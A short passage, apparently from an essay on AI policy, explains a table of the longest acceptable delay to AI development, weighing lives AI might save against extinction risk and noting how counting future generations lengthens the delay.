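The last column shows the longest delay worth accepting for the sake of people now alive, assuming that AI would end all those ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived and that a delay would remove the whole risk. Neither assumption is realistic. AI would probably save fewer lives at first, which would justify a longer delay, but a delay would probably remove only part of the risk, which would justify a shorter one. Counting future generations could justify waiting far longer, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits of AI.
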